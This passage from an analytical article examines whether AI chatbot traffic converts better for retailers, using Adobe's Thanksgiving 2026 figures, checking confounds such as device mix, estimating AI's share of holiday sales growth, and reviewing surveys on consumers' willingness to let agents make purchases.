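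Walmart gains market share only if the chatbot sends it people who would otherwise have bought elsewhere. The new customers Danker mentioned in March suggest this happens. But ChatGPT may also send some of Walmart's customers to other stores, and Walmart's conversion rate doesn't reflect those losses because the shoppers never reach its site.

### What Adobe measured at Thanksgiving

Other retailers saw the same pattern. On Thanksgiving 2026, AI traffic to US shopping sites converted at a rate 74% higher than other traffic, according to Adobe data reported by Scott (2026), in *AI Shopping Traffic Converts 74% Better Than Traditional Browsing*. Adobe had found the opposite in 2025:

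| Period | AI visitors' conversion compared with other visitors' | Example, if other visitors convert at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 49% lower | 1.5% |
| July 2025 | 23% lower | 2.3% |
| Thanksgiving 2026 | 74% higher | 5.2% |

The 2025 results agreed with those of Kaiser and Schulze, who had found that visitors from ChatGPT were less likely to buy than most others, but were becoming more likely to do so. Adobe's latest figure suggests that this trend continued until visitors from AI were more likely to buy than other visitors on average.

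The 74% may overstate the change because it covers a single day. Many people shop on Thanksgiving because of the discounts, and someone who asks a chatbot for the best price on a particular television is close to buying it. In an ordinary month, more people might ask what size of television to get.

The visitors may also have been using different devices. Suppose that people on computers buy on 5% of visits and people on phones on 2%, wherever they come from. If 80% of AI visits but only 30% of other visits are on computers, the average rates are:

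- AI visits: (0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 2%) = 4.4%
- Other visits: (0.3 × 5%) + (0.7 × 2%) = 2.9%

AI traffic converts about 52% better, even though AI has no effect on anyone's decision. Kaiser and Schulze adjusted for device to avoid this kind of error.

Still, a difference in devices could explain the whole change only if it had grown a great deal. If AI visitors were always more likely to be on computers, that should have helped them in 2025 too, when they bought less than other people. Visitors from AI have probably become more likely to buy, perhaps partly because chatbots have better product data and people are more used to choosing products with them.

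Adobe sells marketing software and AI tools to retailers, so it benefits when they worry about how they appear in chatbots. Its counts could still be accurate, and it did publish the unflattering results of 2025, but they would be more convincing if researchers without a commercial interest found the same result.

### How much AI added to holiday sales

Scott reported that US shoppers spent a record $7.1 billion online on Thanksgiving, 10.4% more than a year earlier. Brian Sozzi, executive editor of Yahoo Finance, argued that this was the first season in which AI made a "really, really big difference to the bottom line" for many retailers.

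The conversion figure cannot support that claim without the share of visits that came from AI. Suppose that all the AI visitors would have come anyway and that, without AI, they would have converted at the same rate as everyone else. The extra orders would then be:

increase in orders = share of visits from AI × 0.74

AI would have to account for about 14% of visits to raise orders by 10.4%. In mid-2025, ChatGPT accounted for less than 0.2% of visits to the sites Kaiser and Schulze studied. AI traffic to Shopify stores had since grown about eightfold, according to the first-quarter figures. If ChatGPT traffic to the sites in the study grew as quickly, it would have reached at most 1.6% of visits, enough to add about 1.2% to orders. Traffic probably kept growing during the rest of 2026, but it would have had to grow almost another ninefold to reach 14%.

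This calculation leaves out people who took a chatbot's advice and then typed in a shop's address, and people who used a retailer's own assistant, so AI may have contributed more than the traffic figures suggest. Prices had also risen, so part of the record came from shoppers paying more for the same goods. Walmart's chief financial officer, John David Rainey, told Sozzi that the company's holiday season had started well, but there could be many reasons for that besides AI.

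### Would people let an agent pay?

In a Gartner survey cited by Huxiu, only 11% of consumers were willing to let AI decide on low-risk everyday purchases, while 31% would let it narrow down the options. Walmart had expected agents to be most useful for everyday goods. Many people apparently want help choosing these goods but want to make the final decision themselves.

An earlier poll found much more enthusiasm. According to EMARKETER, 42% of US adults told YouGov in August, probably of 2025, that they were somewhat or very likely to let an agent buy for them if it could guarantee the best possible price. The price guarantee probably explains much of the difference. No agent can check every shop, coupon and delivery charge, so people were judging a better product than any they could use. "Somewhat likely" is also a weak commitment, since respondents didn't have to buy anything.

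The Gartner survey also suggests why people hesitate. Among people who had used AI shopping tools, 54% said they still had to check all the information, and 62% complained of wasted time. If finding a gift takes 20 minutes and checking an agent's suggestion takes 15, the agent saves only five minutes, and it has to be right nearly every time to be worth the trouble.

Checking should be easier for things people have bought before. A customer can approve a reorder of the usual cat litter at a glance, but has to consider a niece's age and height before approving a scooter for her. Routine purchases are therefore a sensible place for agents to start, despite the 11%. Walmart's default of asking for approval would suit people who want to make the final decision themselves.

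People may be more willing to let an agent handle unpleasant tasks than make choices for them. In a survey by the software company Salesforce, also cited by EMARKETER, 68% of shoppers worldwide were interested in agents that could help with returns and exchanges. Salesforce sells AI agents to retailers, so it has an interest in that result. The result is still plausible, because few people enjoy returning things and an agent that makes a mistake with a return label is unlikely to spend the customer's money.
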